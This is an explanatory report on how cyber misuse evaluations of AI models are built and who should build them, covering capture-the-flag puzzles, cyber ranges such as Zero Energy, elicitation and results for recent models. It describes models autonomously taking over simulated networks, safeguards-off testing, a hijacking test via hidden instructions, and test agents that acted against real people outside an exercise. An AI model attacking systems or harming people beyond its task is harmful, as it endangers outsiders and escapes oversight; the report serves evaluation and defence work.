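# Can cyber misuse evaluations of AI models draw on existing cybersecurity expertise?

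## What goes into a cyber misuse evaluation

A cyber misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help people carry out a cyberattack. The models tested are general-purpose ones, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which companies sell for writing, research and programming. A model that can find a flaw in a program so that its owner can repair it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. Evaluators can't tell from a model's design how dangerous it would be if an attacker used it, so they give it hacking tasks under controlled conditions and measure how far it gets.

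Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Most large developers have published thresholds, which are capability levels at which they promise extra precautions. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, the cyber thresholds mostly describe one of two capabilities: enabling people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, or running a whole attack autonomously. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal.

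Governments use the results to anticipate threats and, in the United States since Executive Order 14409, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The public mostly encounters the results through advice based on them. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that after a British test in December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

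That test also provides the newest public evidence of what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's civilian testing body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Results against real, current software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the model-testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and none in the hardest group.

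### Five forms of test

The simplest cyber misuse evaluation is a question set. An evaluator might ask which network port encrypted web traffic uses by default (443), along with a few thousand similar questions, and grade the answers automatically. Question sets are inexpensive and make models easy to compare, but a model can answer security questions well and still fail to break into anything. The questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Once every model scores near the top, evaluators can no longer use the set to tell them apart.

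Practical tasks also become too easy for newer models. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it in July 2026 to compare models in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By September, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it.

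A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". For example, a practice website might have a faulty login form and a flag in the administrator's account. People trained and competed on such puzzles long before anyone gave them to AI models, and success is unambiguous because the solver either recovers the flag or doesn't. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF attempts in April 2026. A year earlier, no model could complete a task at that level. But each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, and the solver knows from the start that a way in exists, which a real attacker may not.

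Cyber ranges partly answer that objection. A range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. On one range, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing commercial research, the models began on one machine with no login details and had to retrieve the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems. A range can show whether a model can plan, recover from dead ends and link one step to the next. It provides much less evidence about whether the model would be caught, because few ranges have defenders.

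In expert red-teaming, security specialists work with the model and follow up whatever looks promising. A specialist might ask it to plan a mock phishing exercise for the staff of an invented firm, then question it about the weak parts of the plan. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes two styles of red-teaming. One works through the fixed steps of a scenario, and the other starts from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money". Experts notice things that nobody thought to script, but they are expensive. AISI also usually tried each scenario only once, which makes it hard to compare models.

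Only an uplift study directly measures how much a model helps a person. It is an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. For example, sixty beginners might get the same practice puzzles, with half allowed to use the model and the other half a search engine. Such studies are slow, and their tasks have to be harmless stand-ins, so the results may not carry over to real attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found that having a model made no significant difference to whether they completed the work. The gap between planning and doing is probably narrower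 in cyber, where attackers already own the computer they work on, but an uplift study that tests only written answers would still miss it.

### How evaluators build one

An evaluation should start from a threat model, a description of who might attack what, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Suppose a small criminal group wants to lock a manufacturer's files and demand a ransom. It can buy stolen passwords, but nobody in it knows how to get from the first compromised computer to the servers that matter. That step is the bottleneck, so an evaluation of this threat should test whether the model would enable the group to complete it. Security professionals already have standard ways of breaking an attack into steps, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use them.

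An evaluation should describe the attacker in as much detail as the attack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that evaluators specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These choices determine much of the later design. For example, prompts should be as clumsy as a novice's if the concern is novices, and a test run on a small computing budget can't show what a state could do with the model. In practice, evaluators and developers often leave these attributes vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared companies' published thresholds and concluded that they typically lack grounding in specific threat models.

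The choice of tasks largely determines what progress an evaluation can detect. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on three suites. On short, single-skill tasks in attacking networks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%, a seemingly small gain. But on multi-stage scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and on real systems with no planted flaw, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Scores on evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Someone worried about poorly monitored networks could therefore reasonably draw a different conclusion from these results than someone worried about well-monitored ones.

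The tasks need an environment that is realistic but closed enough to be safe. AISI once gave its test agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it added before resuming them. Small mistakes in the environment also distort results. On Zero Energy, a router error let the models reach protected systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer systems first.

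Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Testing a model only through a chat window understates what an attacker could do with it, so evaluators connect it to a command line and hacking software, and often ask the developer for a version without its misuse filters. Results also depend heavily on the computing budget. In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text in which models read and write) per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. A model that fails at one budget might therefore succeed with a larger one. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

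A model's score is hard to interpret by itself, so evaluators want a human baseline, which is the time or success rate of skilled people on the same tasks. To measure one, they have to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they can search the internet and what reward will motivate them. Evaluators sometimes use an estimate instead, as AISI did when it estimated that an earlier cyber range, "The Last Ones", would take 20 hours of human work.

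Scoring can also go wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate on them was 59%. The first figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the second to one who gets only a single attempt before being detected. Open-ended written answers have no flag to check, so AISI has used other AI models to mark them from experts' marking guides, and calibrated those models against human experts' scores.

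The last part is judging what the score means for risk, and even a perfect score on Zero Energy left much of that open. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off one family of Windows defences that clashed with the simulation. All this made the task easier than a real attack. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

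Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A score on a simulated network could not establish that, and Haigh's estimate also rests on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds in real organisations, which is knowledge that a machine-learning team doesn't have.

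AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so it is an inference that a criminal could use a model to do what it can do alone. The inference is fairly good, because a model that needs only an objective requires little knowledge from its user. But the user would still have to get past the model's safeguards, find a first way into the network and avoid being noticed by anyone monitoring it. The safeguards may not remain an obstacle for long. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, will probably match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

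Even a well-understood result then has to meet a threshold, and most thresholds depend on words like "significant" or "meaningful" uplift. Jackson and colleagues note that the policy of Magic, a smaller developer, sets a numerical threshold of a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

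### Who develops, runs and interprets the tests

Developing a test, running it and interpreting the results are separate jobs that different bodies can do, and a body well suited to one may be poorly suited to the others. AISI developed Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the network's security design. AISI then tested versions of the models with their safeguards disabled, and the NCSC explained to British organisations what the results meant.

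Model developers do all three for their own products, and they have an obvious interest in the results. AISI, part of the UK's science department, and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, test models for their governments. Security agencies such as the NCSC and the US National Security Agency know the most about real attackers. The United States also has federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, non-profits or companies run for government sponsors. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, operates several of them.

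A third-party evaluator, such as Irregular, is an organisation that builds or runs tests and is neither the model's developer nor a government body. Contractors also work in this field. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models on its own "Cyber Weapon Index" and argues that testing a model without its surrounding tools understates the danger. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so its urgency should be treated with some caution, though AISI's remarks on elicitation support the technical point. University researchers wrote several of the public benchmarks that developers cite, including Cybench, a set of CTFs from Stanford. Non-profits such as METR also develop and run evaluations.

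What any of these bodies can do depends on four inputs:

- Skills, both in attacking and defending networks and in getting a model to perform at its best.
- Information about real attackers and their methods, some of it highly sensitive.
- Access to the model. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, but the Zero Energy result also required safeguards-off access, meaning a version with its refusals and misuse filters reduced or removed.
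- Money, most of it probably for people. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, whereas a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

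## The argument for having third parties build the tests

AI companies still largely decide what outside evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A government that wants tests outside the companies' control has to find someone else to build them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues proposed a way to choose the developer in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo the Oxford Martin School published in January 2025.

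The fifteen authors include staff of AISI and of two organisations that work on evaluations, Apollo Research and SecureBio, so some work for groups that might benefit from public grants. They state that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point.

Thurnherr and colleagues use "developing an evaluation" to mean everything from choosing the risk to deciding how to mark the answers. A builder who knows little about real attackers may therefore make mistakes before writing any tasks.

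### Choosing a builder

The memo describes four approaches. A public body such as AISI can build a test itself, which keeps sensitive information secure and lets it use classified material. But it has to pay for all the work, and no outside group gains experience. It can also hire outside specialists and build the test jointly with them, as AISI did with SpecterOps for Zero Energy. This gives the public body skills it lacks and keeps it in control of the work, but requires more coordination.

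Under the third approach, a public body, a foundation or an AI company gives grants to third parties, which build tests on their own. A university group might get a year of funding to write tasks on evading detection, while a security company tries a different method on the same problem. Several groups can experiment and check one another's results, but the funder has less control over quality and the public has a harder time holding anyone to account. Finally, AI companies can build the tests, voluntarily or because a government requires it. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

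To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues propose criteria in two groups. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is;
- how sensitive the information is, and whether builders need security clearances;
- how urgently anyone needs the test;
- whether the builder has good incentives to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs;
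- how much development costs;
- what technical skills it takes;
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the section that lists them has only eight. The ninth may be the extent to which standard methods exist, or uncertainty about the risk, because both appear in the memo's table of worked examples but not in the list.

Thurnherr and colleagues then sort the candidates in two steps. They first rule out any organisation that lacks the skills, clearances, model access or money to build a given test. To decide which of the remaining candidates should build it, they consider who would be fastest and most efficient, and who is independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they also consider whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work, and how long that would take.

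### The cyber example

Thurnherr and colleagues apply this sort to cyber misuse in an appendix. Their argument takes five sentences and can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Cyber misuse could do great harm to people outside the company that made the model, and threat models are uncertain.
2. Expertise in cybersecurity already exists inside and outside government.
3. A large proportion of the information needed to build the tests is not classified.
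4. Building black-box adversarial tests, which try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, doesn't require extensive access to it.
5. Therefore public bodies should fund several third parties to build cyber misuse tests, and perhaps also require AI companies to build some tests that others can verify.

The premises about expertise, information and access belong to the first step of the sort. If they are true, some third parties can build these tests, but it doesn't follow that third parties should, because a government agency with the same skills could build them too. The conclusion also depends on outside groups being quicker or more inventive, and on public grants leaving them independent enough. Both are plausible, and the memo's general discussion gives them some support, but the cyber example contains no argument for either.

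The premises are also less specific than they look. Even if there are many security experts, they may not be available for this work or know how to test a language model. The claim that "a large proportion" of the relevant information is public has no figure or source. Even a precise figure might not help much, because it wouldn't show whether the classified part would change the test. Suppose 90% of the information needed for a test of ransomware attacks is public, and the rest is an agency's classified knowledge of which step most often defeats criminals. A third party could use all of the public information and still test the wrong step.

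The memo's table is more cautious than its prose. It rates cyber misuse as "medium" for both the specificity of the skills and the sensitivity of the information, without explaining either rating. The table also covers two biology examples, which help show how much each premise matters.

| | Instructions for advanced bioweapons, tested with near-full access to the model | Help with bioweapons from unclassified information, tested by an uplift study | Cyber misuse, tested with black-box adversarial methods |
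|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of skills | High | High | Medium |
| Information | Classified | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity |
| Model access needed | Extensive | None | None |
| Harm to outsiders | High | High | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | High | High |
| Standardisation | Low | Medium | Low |
| Recommended builder | Public bodies | Funded third parties, perhaps also AI companies | Funded third parties, perhaps also AI companies |

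The columns differ most clearly in information and model access. Harm can't explain why the first test goes to public bodies, because it is high in every column. The rarity of the skills can't explain it either, because Thurnherr and colleagues recommend third parties for the uplift study even though they note that few people are proficient at building biosecurity evaluations. If the cyber tests needed classified information and near-full access to the model, the recommendation for them would presumably change to public bodies.

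A need for classified information can rule a builder out at the first step. Some people in private industry hold clearances, but according to Thurnherr and colleagues, large-scale development with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, in some areas, impossible for the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating how often tests need classified material. Much biological testing can target harmless skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method, without requiring clearance.

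The two biology examples differ in both information and access, so they don't show what to do when a test needs classified information but only black-box access. A benchmark based on secret attack methods could be that kind of test. The United States ordered a classified cyber benchmark in 2026 and gave the job to a small group of national security bodies, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That choice differs from the memo's recommendation for cyber, but it may still be consistent with the memo's method.

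The premise about model access also depends on how the model is released. Elsewhere in the memo, Thurnherr and colleagues say that misuse tests for openly released models require deeper access, because attackers will be able to fine-tune those models (retrain them on further examples). They add that it may sometimes be wise to test a closed model as if it were open, in case its weights leak. Black-box tests are therefore most informative about attackers who can reach a model only through the company's own service.

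The memo does state that its framework is "not intended as a sufficiently detailed algorithm". Its main text also discusses a similar uplift study in biology and is more open than the appendix about who should build the test. It leaves that choice to decision-makers, depending on how urgent they think the test is and how much priority they give to preventing the harm. The appendix is best read as an illustration of the method, and it is weak evidence that third parties are the right builders for cyber tests in general.

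The recommendation to fund third parties is also part of a wider plan to create a market in evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to share testing tools, accredit evaluators and negotiate access to models for them. They think direct support may be helpful for two to four years, after which governments could focus on oversight. A year into that period, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described the specialised third-party organisations as "nascent", and all those it counted were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

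### What other industries do

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their framework from a study of how governments oversee risky industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to work out which AI audits public bodies should carry out themselves. Three of the study's five authors also worked on the memo, so the two aren't independent sources of support.

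Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms. For each regime, Stein and colleagues recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

They then rated the conditions in each industry as high, medium or low, using rough stand-ins for things that are hard to measure. For example, they took the scale of possible harm from the UK's National Risk Register and estimated the rarity of skills from salaries. They estimated uncertainty about the risk from the number of international standards and the share still being written. Finally, they compared these ratings with a ranking of how involved the public body was.

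Public bodies tended to take a larger role in audits where four things were high: potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

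Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule from these cases. A government should first ask how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, independence matters most, and either a public body or a private auditor appointed by one should do the audit. Otherwise, the government should ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, it should assign the job to the kind of auditor with those strengths.

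They apply the rule to AI and recommend direct public involvement where a test concerns a critical risk such as national security, needs access to more than a model's inputs and outputs, and uses sensitive information. They think private evaluators under public supervision could handle some black-box tests, especially standardised benchmarks. Even so, they estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing.

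This is useful evidence of what governments usually do, but much weaker evidence of what works. Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the regimes were effective or establish what caused the differences between them. They studied only nine cases, each shaped by politics and history. Some of the ratings are also crude. For example, they rated public attention to an industry's risks by the number of Google News results, which was 43 million for nuclear cybersecurity and about 50,000 for power-grid cybersecurity. That gap probably reflects the search terms at least as much as public concern.

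### Where the two arguments pull apart

Cyber misuse strongly meets some of the conditions that usually lead governments to get involved. A successful attack could harm many people who never used the model, and evaluators don't know which attacks to expect. But two other facts favour outside evaluators. Much of the skill is in private companies, and a black-box test doesn't require anyone to hand over a model's internals.

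The memo and the earlier study seem to conflict on what uncertainty implies. The memo's table assigns the test with medium uncertainty to public bodies and the two with high uncertainty to third parties. In the earlier study's industry cases, more uncertainty goes with more government involvement.

When nobody knows which attacks matter, five groups with different ideas will probably cover more of them than one agency would. But the same uncertainty means there is no settled standard for checking a private tester's work. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standardised.

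Much of the disagreement disappears once building a test is separated from judging its results. Many builders help find threats that a single team would miss, but the results need to be judged by someone accountable to the public. Stein and colleagues' cases fit this division fairly well. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, they report that public bodies judge the audit but every type of actor helps develop it. They expect every type to help develop AI audits too. Their study therefore doesn't contradict the memo's case for third-party builders, but it gives no particular reason to prefer them.

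A private evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. Stein and colleagues consider a private auditor appointed by a public body potentially much more independent than one selected by the company being tested. Public grants to third parties would provide some of that independence, but less oversight than a contract.

Their recommendations don't clearly settle who should run black-box adversarial testing, the method in the memo's cyber example. It needs no access to a model's internals, which favours private evaluators. But it is less standardised than a benchmark, and Stein and colleagues warn that adversarial tests can reveal ways to misuse a model, including for cyberattacks. The memo's premise about classified information covers only what a builder needs at the start. A third party might start with only public information and produce a working attack on software that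 hospitals use, and it would then have to keep that attack secure.

### Two tests put through the sort

Suppose a public body wants fifty new CTF puzzles about common weaknesses in websites. People outside government already write such puzzles for competitions, and the weaknesses are publicly documented. The builder doesn't need access to the model that the public body will test. Stein and colleagues suggest developing tests on open models and then transferring them to closed ones, which should work well for puzzles with a fixed answer. Many organisations would therefore pass the first step.

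At the second step, third parties still look like the best choice. Experienced puzzle writers could start quickly, and a reviewer could check each puzzle by following the intended solution, recovering the flag and looking for shortcuts. An AI company could also write good puzzles, but it might then train its models on them, even by accident. Stein and colleagues' rule leads to a similar conclusion. The potential harm from cyberattacks is still high, but the test needs little sensitive information and is easy to verify, so a private builder under public oversight is reasonable.

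Now suppose the public body wants to know whether a model would help a hostile state cut off power to a region. The builders would need a realistic simulation of the grid's control systems and a realistic account of how the state would attack them. Stein and colleagues rate information about grid cybersecurity as highly sensitive, partly because US rules protect information about critical energy infrastructure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but might not match a state, and that information about a state's maximum capabilities is classified.

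Black-box access might not be enough either. The same paper reports that experts believe determined states could steal the weights of leading models. A state with the weights could fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, so by the memo's criterion the builders should have similar access. Most third parties would now fail the first step.

Those that remained would face a problem at the second, where their work would be hard to verify because a reviewer without access to the restricted information couldn't tell whether the simulated grid resembled the real one. A public body should therefore lead, either by building the test itself or by working with cleared contractors. For example, the contractors might build the simulated network from unclassified material while a security agency added the attack plan.

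Real power grids are only an apparent counterexample. In Stein and colleagues' study, US oversight of grid cybersecurity relies heavily on third parties even though the potential harm and the sensitivity of the information are both high. But they rate uncertainty and verification costs as low. Auditors can check a utility's defences against written standards, and the regulator's main job is to help write those standards. Nobody has a comparable standard for judging whether a new AI model could help to cause a blackout, so the low ratings wouldn't apply to AI testing.

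Some governments would struggle to do this work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that when tests require deep access and clearances, government institutes may be able to run them only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. A country with a vulnerable grid but no leading AI company might have to rely on another government's test. Even for a government with full access, safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, as CSIS points out.

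## Whether security expertise carries over to testing AI models

Security professionals already do much of the work behind cyber misuse evaluations. They write the puzzles, build the simulated networks and take the tests that set human baselines. The memo's premise that expertise exists inside and outside government is therefore true, but "cybersecurity expertise" covers several different jobs. Someone who finds flaws in web browsers may never have broken into a company's network, and few people in either job have worked on a power station's control systems.

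| Kind of expertise | What it contributes to an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in software | CTFs, exploit-writing tasks, and checks on whether a model's attack really works |
| Running whole intrusions | Realistic sequences of steps for a range, and human baselines |
| Building ranges | Simulated networks that behave like real ones and survive repeated testing |
| Threat intelligence (the study of who attacks whom, and how) | Threat models, and a view on whether attackers would bother to use the model |
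| Industrial control systems (the computers that run machinery) | Ranges that represent factories and utilities |
| Defence | Monitoring, detection and response inside a range |
| Elicitation of AI models | Prompts, tools and computing budgets that bring out what a model can do |

All of these except elicitation were established work before language models existed. The memo's argument depends on how much people have to learn before they can apply them to a model. The record so far is good for writing tasks and building networks, weaker for elicitation, and weakest for judging what a score means outside the test.

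### Puzzles written for people

Evaluators could reuse puzzles from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions with little change. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used forty public CTFs to help decide whether Amazon's model was safe to release. Competitions also provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried a puzzle and the organisers know how long the fastest solver took.

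The disadvantage of public competition puzzles is that competitors often publish their solutions, which may then be in a model's training data. AISI commissioned its own puzzles before it adapted any public ones. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work there, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI thought it understood the risks it wanted to model better than competition organisers did.

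By mid-2026 AISI's suite contained 96 tasks, graded by the experience a person would need, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which means more than ten years in the field (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a token limit that AISI had deliberately kept low. Specialists can clearly write hard tasks, but they are struggling to write ones that remain hard as models improve.

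Developers also buy this expertise from other companies. Irregular ran its suites on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, lists an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular among the pre-release tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection had another company, Gray Swan, test whether hidden instructions could hijack the model. A developer may therefore need more than one specialist for AI security testing.

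CTFs are imperfect tests of AI models because they were written to teach or entertain people. Ghanem points out that most run on Linux servers, although corporate networks are full of Windows machines. They usually involve a handful of computers that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A real attacker spends a lot of time on dull work, such as mapping a network and discarding leads that go nowhere. Competition organisers leave this work out because it would bore contestants, but Ghanem thinks it is probably where the difference between human and machine matters most. People experienced in writing CTFs might therefore have to drop some habits that make for good competitions when they design tests for AI models.

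### The ranges AISI built with SpecterOps

Cyber ranges also existed long before AISI needed them, but according to Ghanem, the available ones didn't quite suit its purpose. Some were suited to an older generation of AI systems, trained by trial and error on simple simulated networks. Others were built for training people, and tended to demonstrate one weakness with few other things to try. Software can generate ranges automatically, but the parts tend not to fit together well. In a real company, for example, a document on one machine might reveal how a distant part of the network works, and someone has to plan such connections by hand.

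Ghanem suspected that nobody had built better evaluations because the people with the right skills were busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing.

AISI got help from SpecterOps, whose staff break into clients' networks to test them. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes a statement from AISI thanking the company for its expertise in "designing and building" the ranges. SpecterOps claims that its scenarios use attack routes, which it calls its "greatest hits", that its staff have followed in clients' networks. If so, this is a very direct transfer of expertise. SpecterOps is also selling the product, so its description of itself as a neutral proving ground is best read as advertising.

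AISI has published results on two ranges of this kind. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Its 32 steps run from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways of getting a foothold, and AISI was more interested in what a model could do with one.

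AISI has changed its estimate of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its paper on the two ranges, gives 14 hours, while its later posts give 20. A claim that a model did "20 hours of expert work" therefore relies on an informed guess. Counting steps can also overstate a model's progress. In the paper's best run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%).

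The table gives AISI's main results on these ranges and on Zero Energy. The early averages come from the paper, the later figures from AISI's posts of April and May 2026, and the number of runs on Zero Energy from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
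| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Newest models in the paper (to February 2026) | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
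| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Never finished |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested by mid-2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before it.

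For a while, these ranges distinguished between models that all did well on puzzles and showed where each one got stuck, as AISI wanted. SpecterOps still says in its advertising that "current models struggle" with long chains of attack steps, which was fair when AISI wrote its paper but is now out of date.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An evaluator who mainly wanted to test that ability could start the model beyond the office network, but would need a control-systems specialist to build enough of the industrial part to make the test useful.

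Defence was the biggest omission. In his 2025 talk, Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether a model could avoid a monitoring system, and he planned ranges with realistic monitoring. But The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The builders had plenty of expertise in attack, but adding a competent defence takes different people, and the test then partly measures the defenders' skill.

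Zero Energy partly filled this gap. It had automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and separate systems for the company's general business, IT management and research. In most ranges an expert plants an attack route and checks that it works, but Zero Energy's experts tried to leave no route, and the models still found some. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour unlike anything AISI had seen on its earlier ranges. Recognising what is new in the record of such a run takes an experienced vulnerability researcher.

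The same people were much worse at predicting how models would do. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI knows both security and language models unusually well, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the error. This suggests that a funder should be wary of any builder who promises a test that will last for years.

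Zero Energy also represents only one kind of company. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real networks accumulate. AISI says networks without cloud services are unusual today. Mathur reports that the next version will keep models out of the internal systems they reached by accident and will test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

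### Getting a model to show what it can do

Even well-designed tasks will give a misleadingly low score if the elicitation is poor.

Google's Project Naptime is an early example of security expertise carrying over to testing AI models. In June 2024, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, took tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark on which language models had done badly. They reasoned that a model should have roughly what a human researcher has, so they gave it a code browser, a debugger, a place to run short programs and room to work through many steps. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tasks and from 24% to 76% on another.

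The original scores reflected the set-up at least as much as the models' ability. Anyone who had used them to conclude that language models were bad at this work would have underestimated the risk. Naptime is also good evidence for the memo's premise, because security researchers fixed the problem. They knew what tools the work required because they did it themselves.

A subtler problem is that refusals can hide a model's abilities even from security experts. Amazon's own cybersecurity teams tried to get Nova Premier to write malicious software and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs, but they and the CTF testers worked with the model's safeguards on. Krishna and colleagues report that in one puzzle, content filters stopped the model before it could produce its final answer. In several others, the model described a sound approach but didn't carry it out, which they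 think was probably because of caution from its safety training and not a lack of knowledge.

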